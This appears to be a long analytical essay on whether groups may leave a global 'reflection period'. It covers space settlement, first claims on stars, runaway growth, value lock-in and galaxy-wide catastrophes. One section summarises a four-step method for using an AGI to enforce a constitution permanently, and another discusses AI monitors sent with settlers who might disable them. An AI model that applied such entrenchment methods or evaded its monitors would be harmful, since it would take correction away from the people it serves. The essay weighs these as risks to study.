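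Sharing control could soften this dilemma. For example, several countries might each have the right to approve a flight to Mars, while a flight to another star would need all of them to agree. A group that one country persecuted could then ask another for passage, much as refugees do now. This would work only if the countries remained independent enough to disagree. If one of them owned nearly all the rockets, it could block most of the flights that the others approved.

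### Who could go, and how far?

Even with permission, most groups could not afford to leave. When Haqq-Misra's proposal appeared, Popular Science put the cost of sending supplies to the International Space Station at about $10,000 a pound, or about $22 million a tonne. At that price, sending one tonne for each of the mountain province's three million people would cost about $66 trillion. If launches became a hundred times cheaper, it would still cost $660 billion just to get the cargo into Earth orbit.

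Moving everyone in the province would also take more than sixty years, even if 1,000 ships carrying 100 people each left at every opportunity. In practice, a few thousand people would go and the rest would stay under the government they wanted to escape.

The people who left would probably be healthy, highly trained and either rich or useful to someone rich. A persecuted minority would be among the least likely groups to get seats, because its persecutor might control them. If a province's best engineers and organisers left, the dissenters who stayed could also be weaker, as seems to have happened in Germany when defeated liberals emigrated after 1848. Space settlement therefore seems much better suited to starting a new society than to rescuing an existing one.

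A wealthy benefactor could pay for a poorer group to settle, as Haqq-Misra imagines. But the settlers would need shipments of spare parts for decades, and a benefactor who disliked their new constitution could stop sending them. The settlers would not be truly independent until they could live without these shipments, even if their founding documents guaranteed independence.

Until then, the authority could inspect a settlement on Mars, trade with it, evacuate it or readmit people who changed their minds, though it might have to wait up to 26 months for a ship. Mars is therefore a plausible place for a group to live outside the authority's jurisdiction while still obeying its limits. The authority could allow a small settlement and reconsider later.

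The authority's influence would shrink as the settlement grew. Parrack and Davidson list access to material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth as one advantage of reaching space first. Martians who built ships from local metal could send them anywhere without using a launch site on Earth. The authority might try to prevent this by keeping some vital component scarce, so that Martians always had to ask for more. That would give it the same power over the whole settlement that Cockell fears a local ruler would gain from an oxygen monopoly.

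Settlers bound for another star, however, could get too far ahead for the authority to overtake them. Proxima Centauri, the nearest, is about 4.2 light-years away. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to get there. If the authority waited 38 years before sending another ship, that ship could not arrive first even at the speed of light. If the settlers travelled at four-fifths of light speed, their journey would take just over five years, and a head start of about thirteen months would be enough.

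In a chapter that Cockell summarises in his 2015 introduction, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh describe how people who leave early enough can outrun anyone who sets off after them. Cockell adds that rulers who understood this might start settling the stars themselves to get there first. Allowing such departures could therefore hasten the rush into space that a reflection period is meant to prevent, and whoever reached a new star system first might claim it permanently.

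Passengers on a long space voyage would be unable to leave the ship. Baxter calls such a mission perhaps the purest form of cage. In his novel *Ark*, about 80 young people flee a dying Earth on a voyage of 37 years. Anyone born on such a ship could be middle-aged before seeing another place to live. No one on Earth could reach the passengers, whether to oppress them or to help them.

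## Could those who leave settle the future for those who stay?

The usual argument against letting groups leave concerns the effect on those who stay. If the mountain province's ships reach other stars while everyone else is still debating what to do with them, the debate may end with little left to decide. This could happen because settlers keep whatever they reach first, or because a small group outgrows the rest. Competition might also lead to a future nobody wanted, distance might end any shared discussion, and a community might fix its own values so firmly that no later argument could change them. Some of these dangers require ships, but others could begin in a province whose people wanted only their own laws.

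### Keeping what you reach first

Defence-dominance means that holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. So far it has never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to beat them. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that star systems might favour defenders indefinitely. Once people had invented everything they ever would, no new weapon could upset the balance. Owners might trade some stars or give them away, but the initial division would still largely determine who held the stars in the end.

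The rule for first claims would therefore matter a great deal. Under "finders keepers", the stars would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill adds that a carefully designed procedure could also turn out badly if its principles were mistaken.

He thinks this could become a practical question soon after AI begins to speed up technology. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival.

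One hour of the Sun's full output is more energy than Earth receives from it in 100,000 years, because less than a billionth of that output reaches Earth. Only a group that already had a huge industry in space could launch everything at once. A group that wanted a single star would need far less. If an hour's output were enough to reach the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars, each star's share would be roughly the energy humanity now uses in a week. A large state could supply that much energy, though it could hardly do so in secret.

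There is a physical reason to expect defenders to have the advantage. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) considers a war between galaxies and points out that an invasion ship, unlike a missile, has to slow down when it arrives. It cannot rely on finding equipment there to help it brake, so it must carry its own braking fuel, which it also has to accelerate at the start of the journey.

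The cost rises steeply with speed. Suppose a ship's engine expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light. If *v* is the ship's speed as a fraction of light speed, then:

*mass before braking ÷ mass after braking = ((1 + v) ÷ (1 − v))⁵*

A ship travelling at three-tenths of light speed would need a mass of about 22 tonnes before braking for every tonne that arrived. At six-tenths, it would need about 1,000 tonnes. The first settlers would need just as much mass to brake, but they wouldn't come under attack while slowing down.

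This explains why capturing a distant settlement would take a lot of resources. But a missile does not need to brake, so it could destroy a settlement that an army could not capture. Settlers might then keep their worlds only as long as their neighbours preferred leaving them alone to destroying them. Nobody has fought a war between stars, so permanent claims are a serious possibility but not a certainty.

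How much a departing group could claim depends on its head start. Suppose its ships leave at the beginning of a reflection period, and everyone else sets off at nearly the speed of light when the period ends. The later ships overtake the settlers at this distance:

*distance in light-years = head start in years ÷ (1/v − 1)*

If the settlers travelled at a tenth of light speed and the reflection lasted 10,000 years, they would stay ahead for about 1,100 light-years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so nearly all of it would still be open. At four-fifths of light speed, they would stay ahead for 40,000 light-years. But if the reflection lasted only ten years, these faster settlers would stay ahead for 40 light-years, a range that includes several hundred stars.

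Even if three million people reached the stars first, they could not occupy much of a galaxy themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes how machines might do it for them. A small probe could use local material to build copies of itself. Probes launched in one short burst might eventually settle most of the places anyone ever settles, so a tiny group could claim far more than its share.

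Only a group that had left the restraint could launch missions to settle other stars, since the limits on irreversible acts would forbid them. Defence-dominance would also protect the people who stayed, because the settlers could not easily come back and take Earth. But it would not protect unclaimed stars, and the people who kept their promise to wait would not have claimed any.

### Growing faster than everyone else

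A province would not have to break any limits to grow. Suppose it has left only the jurisdiction, and its new laws encourage saving, long working hours and large families. It and a few allies hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and grow by 5 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 1 per cent. The others start with 99 times as much, so the two sides draw level when:

*(1.05 ÷ 1.01)ᵗ = 99, which gives t ≈ 118 years*

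That is a very short time in a reflection of 10,000 years. With the mountain province's 0.03 per cent of humanity and the same share of resources, it would take about 209 years.

The calculation assumes that both growth rates stay constant. If the leavers grew by 2 per cent instead of 5, a group with 1 per cent of resources would need about 466 years instead of 118. At 5 per cent, their economy would be about 320 times its original size after 118 years, and they would need room for that growth. The calculation also assumes that nobody else copies whatever is making the leavers rich, and that no government blocks their trade or sends troops.

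In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines these assumptions for a country that leads in AI. If every country grows at the same steady rate, their shares of the world economy never change. But after AGI, an economy could use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output, and growth might keep speeding up. In Davidson's simple model of this, an economy of starting size *Y₀* follows:

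*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)*

Here *k* sets how strongly an economy's size affects its growth rate. An economy twice as large takes half as long to double. On this model, a group with 1 per cent of the world's output would take 99 times as long to double its output as the rest of the world trading together. A small province that left would therefore fall further and further behind.

Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the others. The United States has about a quarter now. He thinks its share could reach about 70 per cent if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. It would therefore be much more worrying if a superpower and its allies left than if a religious province did.

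Even then, others could catch up by copying. Japan and China once grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technologies that already existed. To prevent this, a leader would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, guard against spies and keep its machines out of foreign hands. Davidson doubts that a country could do this without a very large, well-coordinated effort, though he is unsure how strong these forces would be after AGI.

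A reflection period could weaken this reply, because people who stayed might have agreed not to use the technologies that were making the leavers rich. They could copy those technologies only by giving up part of the pause. If the pause covered AI research, a group that left and resumed the research would quickly get ahead. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. This would require that others not attack the nation or impose a very strong trade embargo on it. The commenter also thinks copying would get harder once AI systems did the secret work, since there would be no human employees to recruit as spies.

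Davidson expects such a lead to end eventually, because the leader would reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. But if the leader had 90 per cent of the world's output at its peak and took the same share of the solar system's resources, it could keep 90 per cent for good. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent could use its lead to seize more than 90.

Faster growth is therefore most dangerous when a group can turn it into permanent claims. A province that grew rich on Earth while obeying the limits would change world politics. Its neighbours might strongly dislike that, but they could still respond over the following century by changing their own laws or learning from it. But the province's wealth would make the limits harder to enforce against it, so an authority could not ignore its growth just because nobody had built a starship yet.

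### Futures that nobody chooses

The leavers might lose control of the future as well. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers therefore had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have refused the change if given a choice.

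Assadi thinks that one of three conditions would have to hold for people to escape a future like this:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but have results people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate groups enforce such bans together.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its competitors without losing its territory.

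He turns this into a minimum probability by multiplying the chances that each condition fails:

*P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if neither of the others)*

Someone who put these three probabilities at 70, 60 and 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 21 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To get below 1 per cent, they would need to be almost certain that one condition holds or fairly confident that all three do. The formula works only if competition is certain to win when all three conditions are missing, and Assadi finds it hard to see how competition could lose in that case.

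A right to leave the restraint would remove the first condition, because a government cannot effectively ban something if anyone who wants to do it may opt out. It would also weaken coordination. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, avoided overfishing in the 1970s without any outside authority. They divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. That system would have been hard to maintain if one boat could leave it and fish anywhere.

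In space, the leavers might suffer the same fate as the hunter-gatherers. Assadi cites a scenario from Hanson in which groups that use resources only to reproduce and claim more space gradually displace groups that use them for anything else. For example, the mountain province might send out a hundred ships to spread its faith. The crews that spent the least time praying could build new ships soonest. After enough generations, most settlers might be descended from crews that had given up prayer.

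Leaving only the jurisdiction would create much weaker pressure. Provinces with different labour laws would compete as countries already do, and competition between countries has not eliminated weekends. Assadi notes that many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. They can do this because they are far richer than they need to be to survive. Technology also changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate a bad practice before conditions change. He warns that both protections could disappear if growth and invention slowed, which is more likely over thousands of years than over ten.

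Competition might also produce something people would recognise as good. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) traces human values to the same harsh competition that shaped every other species. That process produced people who love their children, so it might produce decent beings again. But human parents needed love to raise helpless infants, and digital minds that could copy themselves in seconds might not need it. Assadi mentions the possibility that such minds would even stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete. Competition's past good results therefore give only limited reassurance about what it would do to minds so different from ours.

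Assadi does not recommend a world government, because it could turn tyrannical or decay, and it might not last. A world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have governed for at most about 0.2 per cent of the time Earth has left, on MacAskill's lower figure.

A strong defensive advantage could exist without anyone ruling the world. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. With a similar advantage, people who stayed behind in a reflection period could go on living and arguing as they wished, whatever the settlers had become. But the islanders' protection depended on the limits of other people's technology, and it ended when better ships arrived.

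If defence were dominant, competition would shape the future less than Hanson's scenario implies. The owners of a star could waste half its energy on music, and a more efficient neighbour still couldn't take it from them. Competition would matter mainly during the rush for unclaimed stars, when it would reward whoever moved fastest. The winners could then keep what they had taken, so a fairly short race might determine who controls those stars for a very long time.

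### Out of contact

Settlers who threatened no one could still end humanity's shared deliberation by travelling too far away. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 post about separating deliberation from competition raised this. If groups raced to settle space, some ships would travel too far apart ever to communicate again.

The commenter suggested several ways to cope. People could pause before settling space, or finish deliberating and bargaining first. They could also equip each ship to decide well by itself, for example with digital copies of its owners' minds and of anyone they might want to consult. Or they could send the ships ahead and transmit instructions later, with a code to prove the instructions were genuine.

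Christiano was broadly optimistic about all of these. He expected advanced digital minds to think perhaps a million times faster than people, while ships would take decades or millennia to arrive. A 100-year journey would then allow 100 million years' worth of thought. He also thought that anyone who wanted to could have a trusted delegate on every ship.

He guessed that each year of delay would reduce the future's value by about a billionth. A 10,000-year reflection would then reduce it by one part in 100,000, so there would be little reason to hurry unless someone else might get there first.

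The commenter replied that biological humans would deliberate much more slowly, and Christiano agreed. His best guess, which he did not think especially likely to be right, was that agreements would be reached quickly first, so that people who wanted to take years or decades over their decisions would not fall far behind. But he expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space.

Early agreements would help people who wanted to stay in touch but might otherwise drift apart. They would have much less effect on a group that had a right to withdraw from them, or on a holdout that had never signed. Ending contact might be one of the mountain province's main reasons for leaving, since its children would no longer hear arguments against their faith.

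Distance would usually slow contact without ending it. A message to Proxima Centauri and its reply would take about eight and a half years, which is still workable. With a settlement 1,000 light-years away, each exchange would take 2,000 years, so a 10,000-year reflection would have time for only five. Permanent separation would occur at much greater distances. Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from one another in tens of billions of years.

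80,000 Hours suggests agreements to ensure that uncrewed missions can respond to messages after launch, so that a later consensus could change their course. That would solve the technical problem of redirecting a mission, but settlers who received a message could still refuse to obey it. The site also warns that independent settlement could make it much harder for all of humanity to agree on anything, such as a ban on a powerful weapon.

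People who lost touch with a settlement could still decide what to do with everything the settlers had not taken. They would lose the chance for all of humanity to decide together, which matters, but less than losing the stars would.

A community could also cut itself off by leaving the discussion and refusing to listen. This would be much easier to reverse than a journey of 1,000 light-years, because its members' grandchildren could start listening again.

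### Fixing a community's values for good

The grandchildren might not be able to start listening if the community had fixed its values permanently. MacAskill's essay for Forethought summarises a method from *AGI and Lock-in* by which a government could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives that AGI enough power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building soldiers and police robots that obey the constitution.
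3. It stores copies in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means. In the mountain province, the first generation's reading of scripture could still bind the three-hundredth generation. A single country could do this within its own borders, so the province would only have to leave the jurisdiction to do the same, unless the limits on irreversible acts covered such systems.

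People could also lock in their own beliefs without leaving, like the zealot who chooses to be certain. MacAskill adds that they could guard against later changing their minds, since someone who chose a desire to obey a religious teacher could also choose a desire to keep it. He thinks this might spread well beyond extremists, because communities could put strong pressure on members to make their disgust at unpopular opinions unshakeable.

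Societies have usually escaped their founders' mistakes partly because the founders died. The physicist Max Planck thought science advanced more because younger scientists replaced older ones than because the older ones changed their minds, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. Longer lives and children designed to share their parents' beliefs would both remove this source of change.

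The danger to outsiders still depends on how much of the world the community holds, and the mountain province holds very little. MacAskill thinks a country's fixed constitution could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power or eventually came to dominate the world. A stable share would be easier to keep if defence had the advantage over attack.

Fixed values would also make early claims to the stars harder to correct. Settlers who had taken too much might decide to give some of it back, perhaps after thousands of years of complaints, but they never would if their constitution forbade it and an AI enforced that constitution. A community's private decision to fix its values could do the most harm to outsiders in this case. The combination of early claims and fixed values is quite plausible, because people who were certain they knew humanity's purpose would have reasons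 both to leave early and to make sure their descendants agreed with them.

### Would it be safer to keep everyone together?

Keeping everyone together would not remove the danger of lock-in, because a world authority could use the same four steps on a much larger scale. MacAskill introduces the steps using the example of a power that already dominates the world. Even a short time in office could be enough to reach lock-in escape velocity.

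The damage from a permanent mistake depends on how much of the future its maker controls. As a rough comparison, suppose a world authority controls the whole future and has a 5 per cent chance of ruining it through such a mistake. The expected loss is 5 per cent of the future. If a province controlled 0.03 per cent of the future and were certain to ruin its share, the loss would be only 0.03 per cent. The province would have to control 5 per cent of the future for its expected loss to match the authority's.

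This doesn't make the province's departure a good thing, since the authority could still make its own mistake afterwards. But it counts against preventing a small loss by giving the authority powers that make a total loss even slightly more likely. If stopping the province raised the authority's risk from 5 per cent to 5.1, the expected loss from that increase would be greater than the loss from the province's certain failure.

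Independent groups could also act as a hedge. Imagine that one world body has a 20 per cent chance of a permanent mistake. Now divide the future equally among ten groups that each have the same 20 per cent chance, but whose mistakes have nothing to do with one another. The chance that all ten go wrong is about one in ten million:

*0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001*

But the average loss is still 20 per cent, because on average two of the ten groups will fail. Dividing the future this way makes total failure extremely unlikely without making success any more common. People who care most about avoiding total failure will value that highly. Someone who wants as much of the future as possible to go well gains nothing from the division itself. If the smaller groups were more careless and each had a 30 per cent chance of failure, that person would prefer the single body.

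Real groups would also share many of their mistakes. Ancient Greece had hundreds of independent city-states, yet slavery was common throughout the region. Ten colonies founded by one culture in the same century might also all make the same mistake. The mountain province would be a better hedge against this than a colony of people who thought like everyone on Earth, even if most people on Earth found its views absurd.

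The hedge would be more valuable if successful groups could help the others. If one group discovered that the others were treating digital minds cruelly, it could tell them, and some might listen. For this to work, the groups would have to stay in contact and remain able to change. Ten isolated groups with fixed constitutions would protect against total failure, but they could not learn from one another. Even that protection would fail if one group's catastrophe destroyed the rest.

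Groups that leave can serve as a hedge against the world authority going wrong only if it cannot reach them. A province on Earth offers some protection but might not survive an authority with obedient robot soldiers. A distant star system would be much safer because of its distance, which would also prevent anyone from making its settlers give back what they had taken. It would be inconsistent to count that distance as protection if the authority is mistaken but not as a danger if the settlers are.

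The case for preventing departures is therefore strongest against a group that abandons the shared restraint and claims stars while others hold back. Even if a world authority is flawed, those stars would still be lost to everyone else, and defence-dominance would protect the settlers' claims as well as Earth. Competition would make the race for stars worse, and fixed values would make its results harder to reverse. These dangers would be much smaller in a reflection of a few years than in one of 10,000, because the settlers' head start would be shorter.

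The case is much weaker against a province that leaves only the jurisdiction. Faster growth and unchangeable beliefs would give its neighbours good reasons to watch it, but in a small province neither would settle much of the future unless the province also gained a large share of the world's power or of space. If a group did go to the stars, the number of stars it took would matter more than the fact that it had gone. The mountain province's 0.03 per cent share of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars would be 30 million. If it took only those, everyone else could still decide what to do with the other 99.97 per cent.

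## Do the dangers grow as independent groups multiply?

The mountain province might take no more than its share of the stars, but other groups could follow it. Some dangers depend on how many groups make their own decisions, even if none ever becomes powerful. With enough groups, one might cause an accident that kills everyone. The groups might also fight each other or stop contributing to things that most of them want.

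### Accidents that spread

Supporters of space settlement often argue that it would make humanity safer, since an asteroid that destroyed Earth would leave Mars unharmed. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, agrees about disasters that stay in one place but argues that others could spread across a whole galaxy. The examples include:

- Vacuum decay could happen if empty space has a more stable state to fall into. An experiment that set it off would create a bubble that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed all matter in its path.
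- Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.
- Self-replicating machines could spread from star to star and attack any civilisation they found.

Stone guessed that vacuum decay had a 50 per cent chance of being physically possible, and strange matter 20 per cent. The list of such dangers is probably incomplete, because people today may know too little physics to foresee others, just as an ancient Roman could not have predicted how AI might bring down a civilisation.

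Suppose each independent group has a probability *p* of causing such a disaster in any one century. With *N* groups over *T* centuries:

*chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^(N·T)*

If *p* is 0.01 per cent and the groups last for 100 centuries, the risk is about 1 per cent for one group, 10 per cent for ten, 63 per cent for a hundred, and more than 99.99 per cent for a thousand. For a thousand groups to have a combined risk of 1 per cent, each would have to reduce its own risk to about one in ten million per century.

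The formula assumes that every group has the same risk in every century and that groups behave independently of one another. Real groups would be less independent. If they all used the same AI system with the same safety rules, they would probably all avoid a dangerous experiment or all try it, and a thousand groups might be little more dangerous than one.

The groups would also share the same laws of physics. If vacuum decay is impossible, no number of groups could cause it. If the chance that it is possible is 50 per cent, as Stone guesses, the total risk from it could never exceed 50 per cent, however many groups there were.

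Even so, accidents that spread would reverse the case for using independent groups as a hedge. If ten groups each have a 20 per cent chance of failure, they are extremely unlikely to all fail. But if any one group's failure would destroy the other nine, the chance of total disaster is about 89 per cent.

### How many settlements would be safest?

Toby Ord commented on Stone's post with a simple model in which settlements are both a backup and a source of danger. In any century, each planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. If any planet survives, its people can resettle the others. For a small number of planets, *n*, the chance per century that nobody survives is roughly:

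*0.1ⁿ + n ÷ 1,000,000*

The risk is about 10 per cent with one planet and about 1 per cent with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million, and then rises, reaching about 63 per cent with a million planets.

Ord made these numbers up to illustrate the idea, but the safest number of planets does not depend heavily on them. If the chance of destroying everyone were a thousand times smaller, the safest number would rise only from six to nine. A few settlements provide most of the benefit of having backups, and after that each new one mainly adds risk.

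Ord also suspects that the number of separate governments matters more than the number of people, because a well-run star system can restrain its most careless citizen, but there may be nobody to restrain the most careless star system in a galaxy. On this view, the mountain province would add little to the danger by setting up its own courts and schools, as long as inspectors could still check its laboratories. It would become another independent source of risk if it no longer accepted outside restraint.

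Within the Solar System, a few extra settlements would therefore probably make humanity safer. If a virus escaped from a laboratory on Earth, people on Mars could refuse to let ships land. Stone thinks setting off vacuum decay might take at least the energy of a star, and a settlement would find it hard to hide an attempt to collect that much energy from the Sun. Beyond the Solar System, there could eventually be billions of settlements, each with its own star and no neighbour close enough to notice what it was building.

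### Could anyone really destroy a galaxy?

Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied to Stone's list item by item. He thought an advanced civilisation could watch for hostile self-replicating machines and destroy them before they became too strong. He pointed out that the collapse of a society, also on the list, would not normally spread from one star system to all the others. Stone had included superintelligent AI and hostile aliens on the expectation that attackers would have the advantage, but Finnveden thought defenders were more likely to have it.

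They also disagreed about vacuum decay. Stone had based the 50 per cent figure on a survey, but Finnveden noted that the survey question was whether vacuum decay could happen at all. Respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology could produce anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden replied that physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could make one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

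Finnveden is right that something can be physically possible and still out of everyone's reach. But he accepted that vacuum decay might be a serious danger and admitted that he knew little about several of the stranger items. His reply shortens the list, which should lower estimates of *p*, but it does not refute the calculation, because a single real danger would be enough.

Other commenters thought people would find a way to enforce a few essential laws, for example by sending AI monitors with the settlers. One expected superintelligent AI to arrive before any interstellar civilisation and to govern it from the start. Stone thought the first ships might leave before such an AI existed. Faster ships could probably catch up with them later and invite the settlers to join a shared system of government, but the settlers might refuse.

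A monitor would let settlers live under their own laws without escaping the restraint. It would have to work for thousands of years among people who might want to disable it, and recognise dangers that nobody knew about when the ship left. Its makers could send it new instructions, but then whoever controlled those instructions would have power over every settlement. If they sent none, the settlers might have to live indefinitely with whatever the authority believed at launch.

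Stone's original post set even more demanding requirements for a safe system of government. The government would have to know every route to a galactic disaster, detect any activity that might lead to one, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. Stone admitted that these requirements "basically describe God", and a right to leave is supposed to protect people from that kind of authority.

### Powerful, divergent and abundant

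Stone was less confident in a 2026 sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, and put the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day". Stone also now expected defenders to have the advantage in space, after predicting the opposite in 2025.

The sequel argues that disaster becomes inevitable only when groups are powerful, abundant and divergent, meaning that they act independently and may develop different values. Removing any one of these three features would greatly reduce the danger.

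An authority could make groups less powerful by limiting what each owned. If setting off vacuum decay took the energy of ten stars, no group would be allowed more than nine. But two groups with five stars each could combine them, so someone would also have to supervise alliances and be strong enough to break them up. Stone worries that such an enforcer would conflict with free will and might abuse its position. Neighbours could enforce the limit together instead, but among billions of civilisations some would probably ignore it.

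There would be fewer independent groups if people sent only robots to other stars, to gather energy for projects at home. People could also live in virtual worlds that gave them no way to affect anything outside. This might suit the mountain province well, since it could have its own world and laws without endangering anyone. But its people would depend on whoever ran the computers at least as much as Martian settlers would depend on whoever ran the oxygen plant.

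Stone thinks divergence may be the easiest feature to remove. Advanced civilisations might come to agree about morality, or at least about not running experiments that could destroy the universe, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. This is a reason to settle the question of such experiments before anyone leaves for the stars, which would be a much smaller task for a reflection period than agreeing on humanity's purpose.

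Even that agreement might not last. In 2025, Stone thought the most likely motive for deliberately destroying a galactic civilisation would be a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale. A group might therefore break the rule out of compassion, after careful thought. A community that thinks differently can notice mistakes others miss, but it may also conclude that such destruction is justified.

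### Would separate worlds go to war?

Groups might also destroy one another on purpose. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people should not settle space even if they become able to. According to Crawford, a planetary scientist who supports settlement, Deudney's reasons are that settlements might fight over resources or go to war with Earth, and that someone might push an asteroid towards an enemy's planet.

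Deudney also fears that an independent Mars could leave people on Earth less free. A world government with no outside enemies would not need an army to fight them. If Mars became independent, Earth's government would have a possible enemy again and might restrict its citizens' freedom in the name of security. A group that left a reflection period to escape an overbearing authority could therefore make that authority worse for everyone who remained, even if the group never attacked anyone.

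In 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, made a broader case against settling space. Torres expects settlers to evolve into many species with their own cultures, religions and politics. The argument draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of attack. Torres predicts that civilisations would "wallow in perpetual anxiety" whenever they were not fighting.

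The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that aggression and attachment to territory come from biological evolution, so beings who no longer evolved that way would probably lose them. This is too optimistic, because if settlers compete for unclaimed stars, the groups that care most about territory may still end up with most of it, whether or not their members have bodies.

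His argument about logistics is better. An army sent to another star would face defenders already there, who could destroy whatever it had come to take. Plunder would make little sense while billions of stars had no owner. A group that wanted to spread its religion could do so by radio, using far fewer resources.

Ćirković also doubts that anyone could build a weapon able to destroy a galaxy. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least ten million years and as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. This rules out one kind of weapon, but vacuum decay would need only enough energy to start it. Ćirković dismisses worries about vacuum decay as speculation, which is fair but doesn't show that it can't happen.

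Ćirković adds that Torres's argument would also apply to Earth. People will probably become more varied whether or not they leave, and an aggressor can reach its enemies far more easily on one planet than across a galaxy. If variety leads to war, governments would have to suppress it everywhere. He finds this repugnant because many of history's worst crimes, such as the crusade against the Cathars, came from attempts to make people the same.

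Deudney and Ćirković both think distance matters, and their arguments together suggest that war is a greater danger within the Solar System than beyond it. In a passage quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Deudney warns that energy beams might cross the inner Solar System about as quickly as missiles now travel between continents. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, while a long-range missile takes around half an hour to reach its target. An independent Mars could therefore threaten Earth much as nuclear powers now threaten each other.

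A beam aimed at another star would take years to arrive. Finnveden mentions an argument that people could defend themselves by moving unpredictably, so that a narrow beam would miss. A space station could move this way but a planet could not, so the defence would work less well for settlers on planets.

Ćirković also wants people in space because he expects a natural disaster to eventually destroy a humanity that stays on Earth. He gives the traditional estimate for the largest asteroid impacts as about one in 100 million per year, which comes to about one in 10,000 over a 10,000-year reflection. That risk is a good reason to settle space eventually, but a poor reason to let groups leave during a pause.

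### A federation of planets

Crawford accepts many of Deudney's fears but thinks better institutions could deal with them. He wants settlements to belong to a federation from the day they are founded. Each settlement would govern its own affairs, and a central government would keep the peace and protect individual rights. He thinks this would also make it harder for a local ruler to become a tyrant, since residents could appeal to someone outside the settlement.

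His model is the United States, which began with thirteen states and added thirty-seven more without redesigning its government. He thinks Mars could join a federation much as Hawaii joined the United States despite being far from the other states. He measures distance by how long a message takes, an idea he borrows from Deudney. A letter from New Hampshire to Georgia could take weeks in 1787, while a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto.

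But a federation has to enforce its decisions as well as send them. In 1787, soldiers could arrive within weeks or months of a letter. Troops bound for Mars might have to wait two years to launch, so the central government would have to rely mainly on the settlement's need for supplies.

Deudney also considered an interplanetary federation but dismissed it as impractical, partly because attempts to turn the British Empire into a federation had failed. Crawford finds that comparison forced. He acknowledges a weakness in his own example, since the American states fought a civil war when the South tried to secede, but argues that they would probably have fought many more wars with each other without a union. That may be true, but the union survived because it used force to stop some of its members from leaving.

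Crawford also mentions an argument by Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations, that Americans thought of themselves as one people before they created a common government. People who leave because they reject humanity's shared project would feel much less of such a common identity. A federation would therefore be harder to build with settlers who had gone to Mars to get away than with those who had gone for work or adventure.

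A federation would allow groups in the Solar System considerable self-government while still restraining them. Its central government might share some functions with the authority that people wanted to leave, but with written limits on its power. The plan fails between stars by Crawford's own measure, because a message to Proxima Centauri would take more than four years, far longer than any letter took in 1787, and troops would take even longer.

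### Aims that many people share

Groups that never caused an accident or a war could still leave one another worse off. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor use the term "moral public goods" for things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally, such as an end to factory farming. They think nobody may pay for these goods, even when everyone would be happier if everyone paid.

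In a simple example, a hundred groups own one star each. Every group has a private project, such as a monument to its ancestors, and values devoting one star's energy to it at 10. All the groups also want new worlds full of happy people, but each group values these at only 1 per star, no matter who provides the star.

If each group spends its star on its own project, such as a monument, each gets 10. If all of them spend their stars on happy worlds, each gets 100. If one group then leaves to build its monument, it gets 10 from the monument and 99 from the worlds the others create, so it is 9 better off. Each of the others loses 1, for a total loss of 99. If ninety groups leave, the ten that remain get 10 each, the same as if every group had spent its star on its own project.

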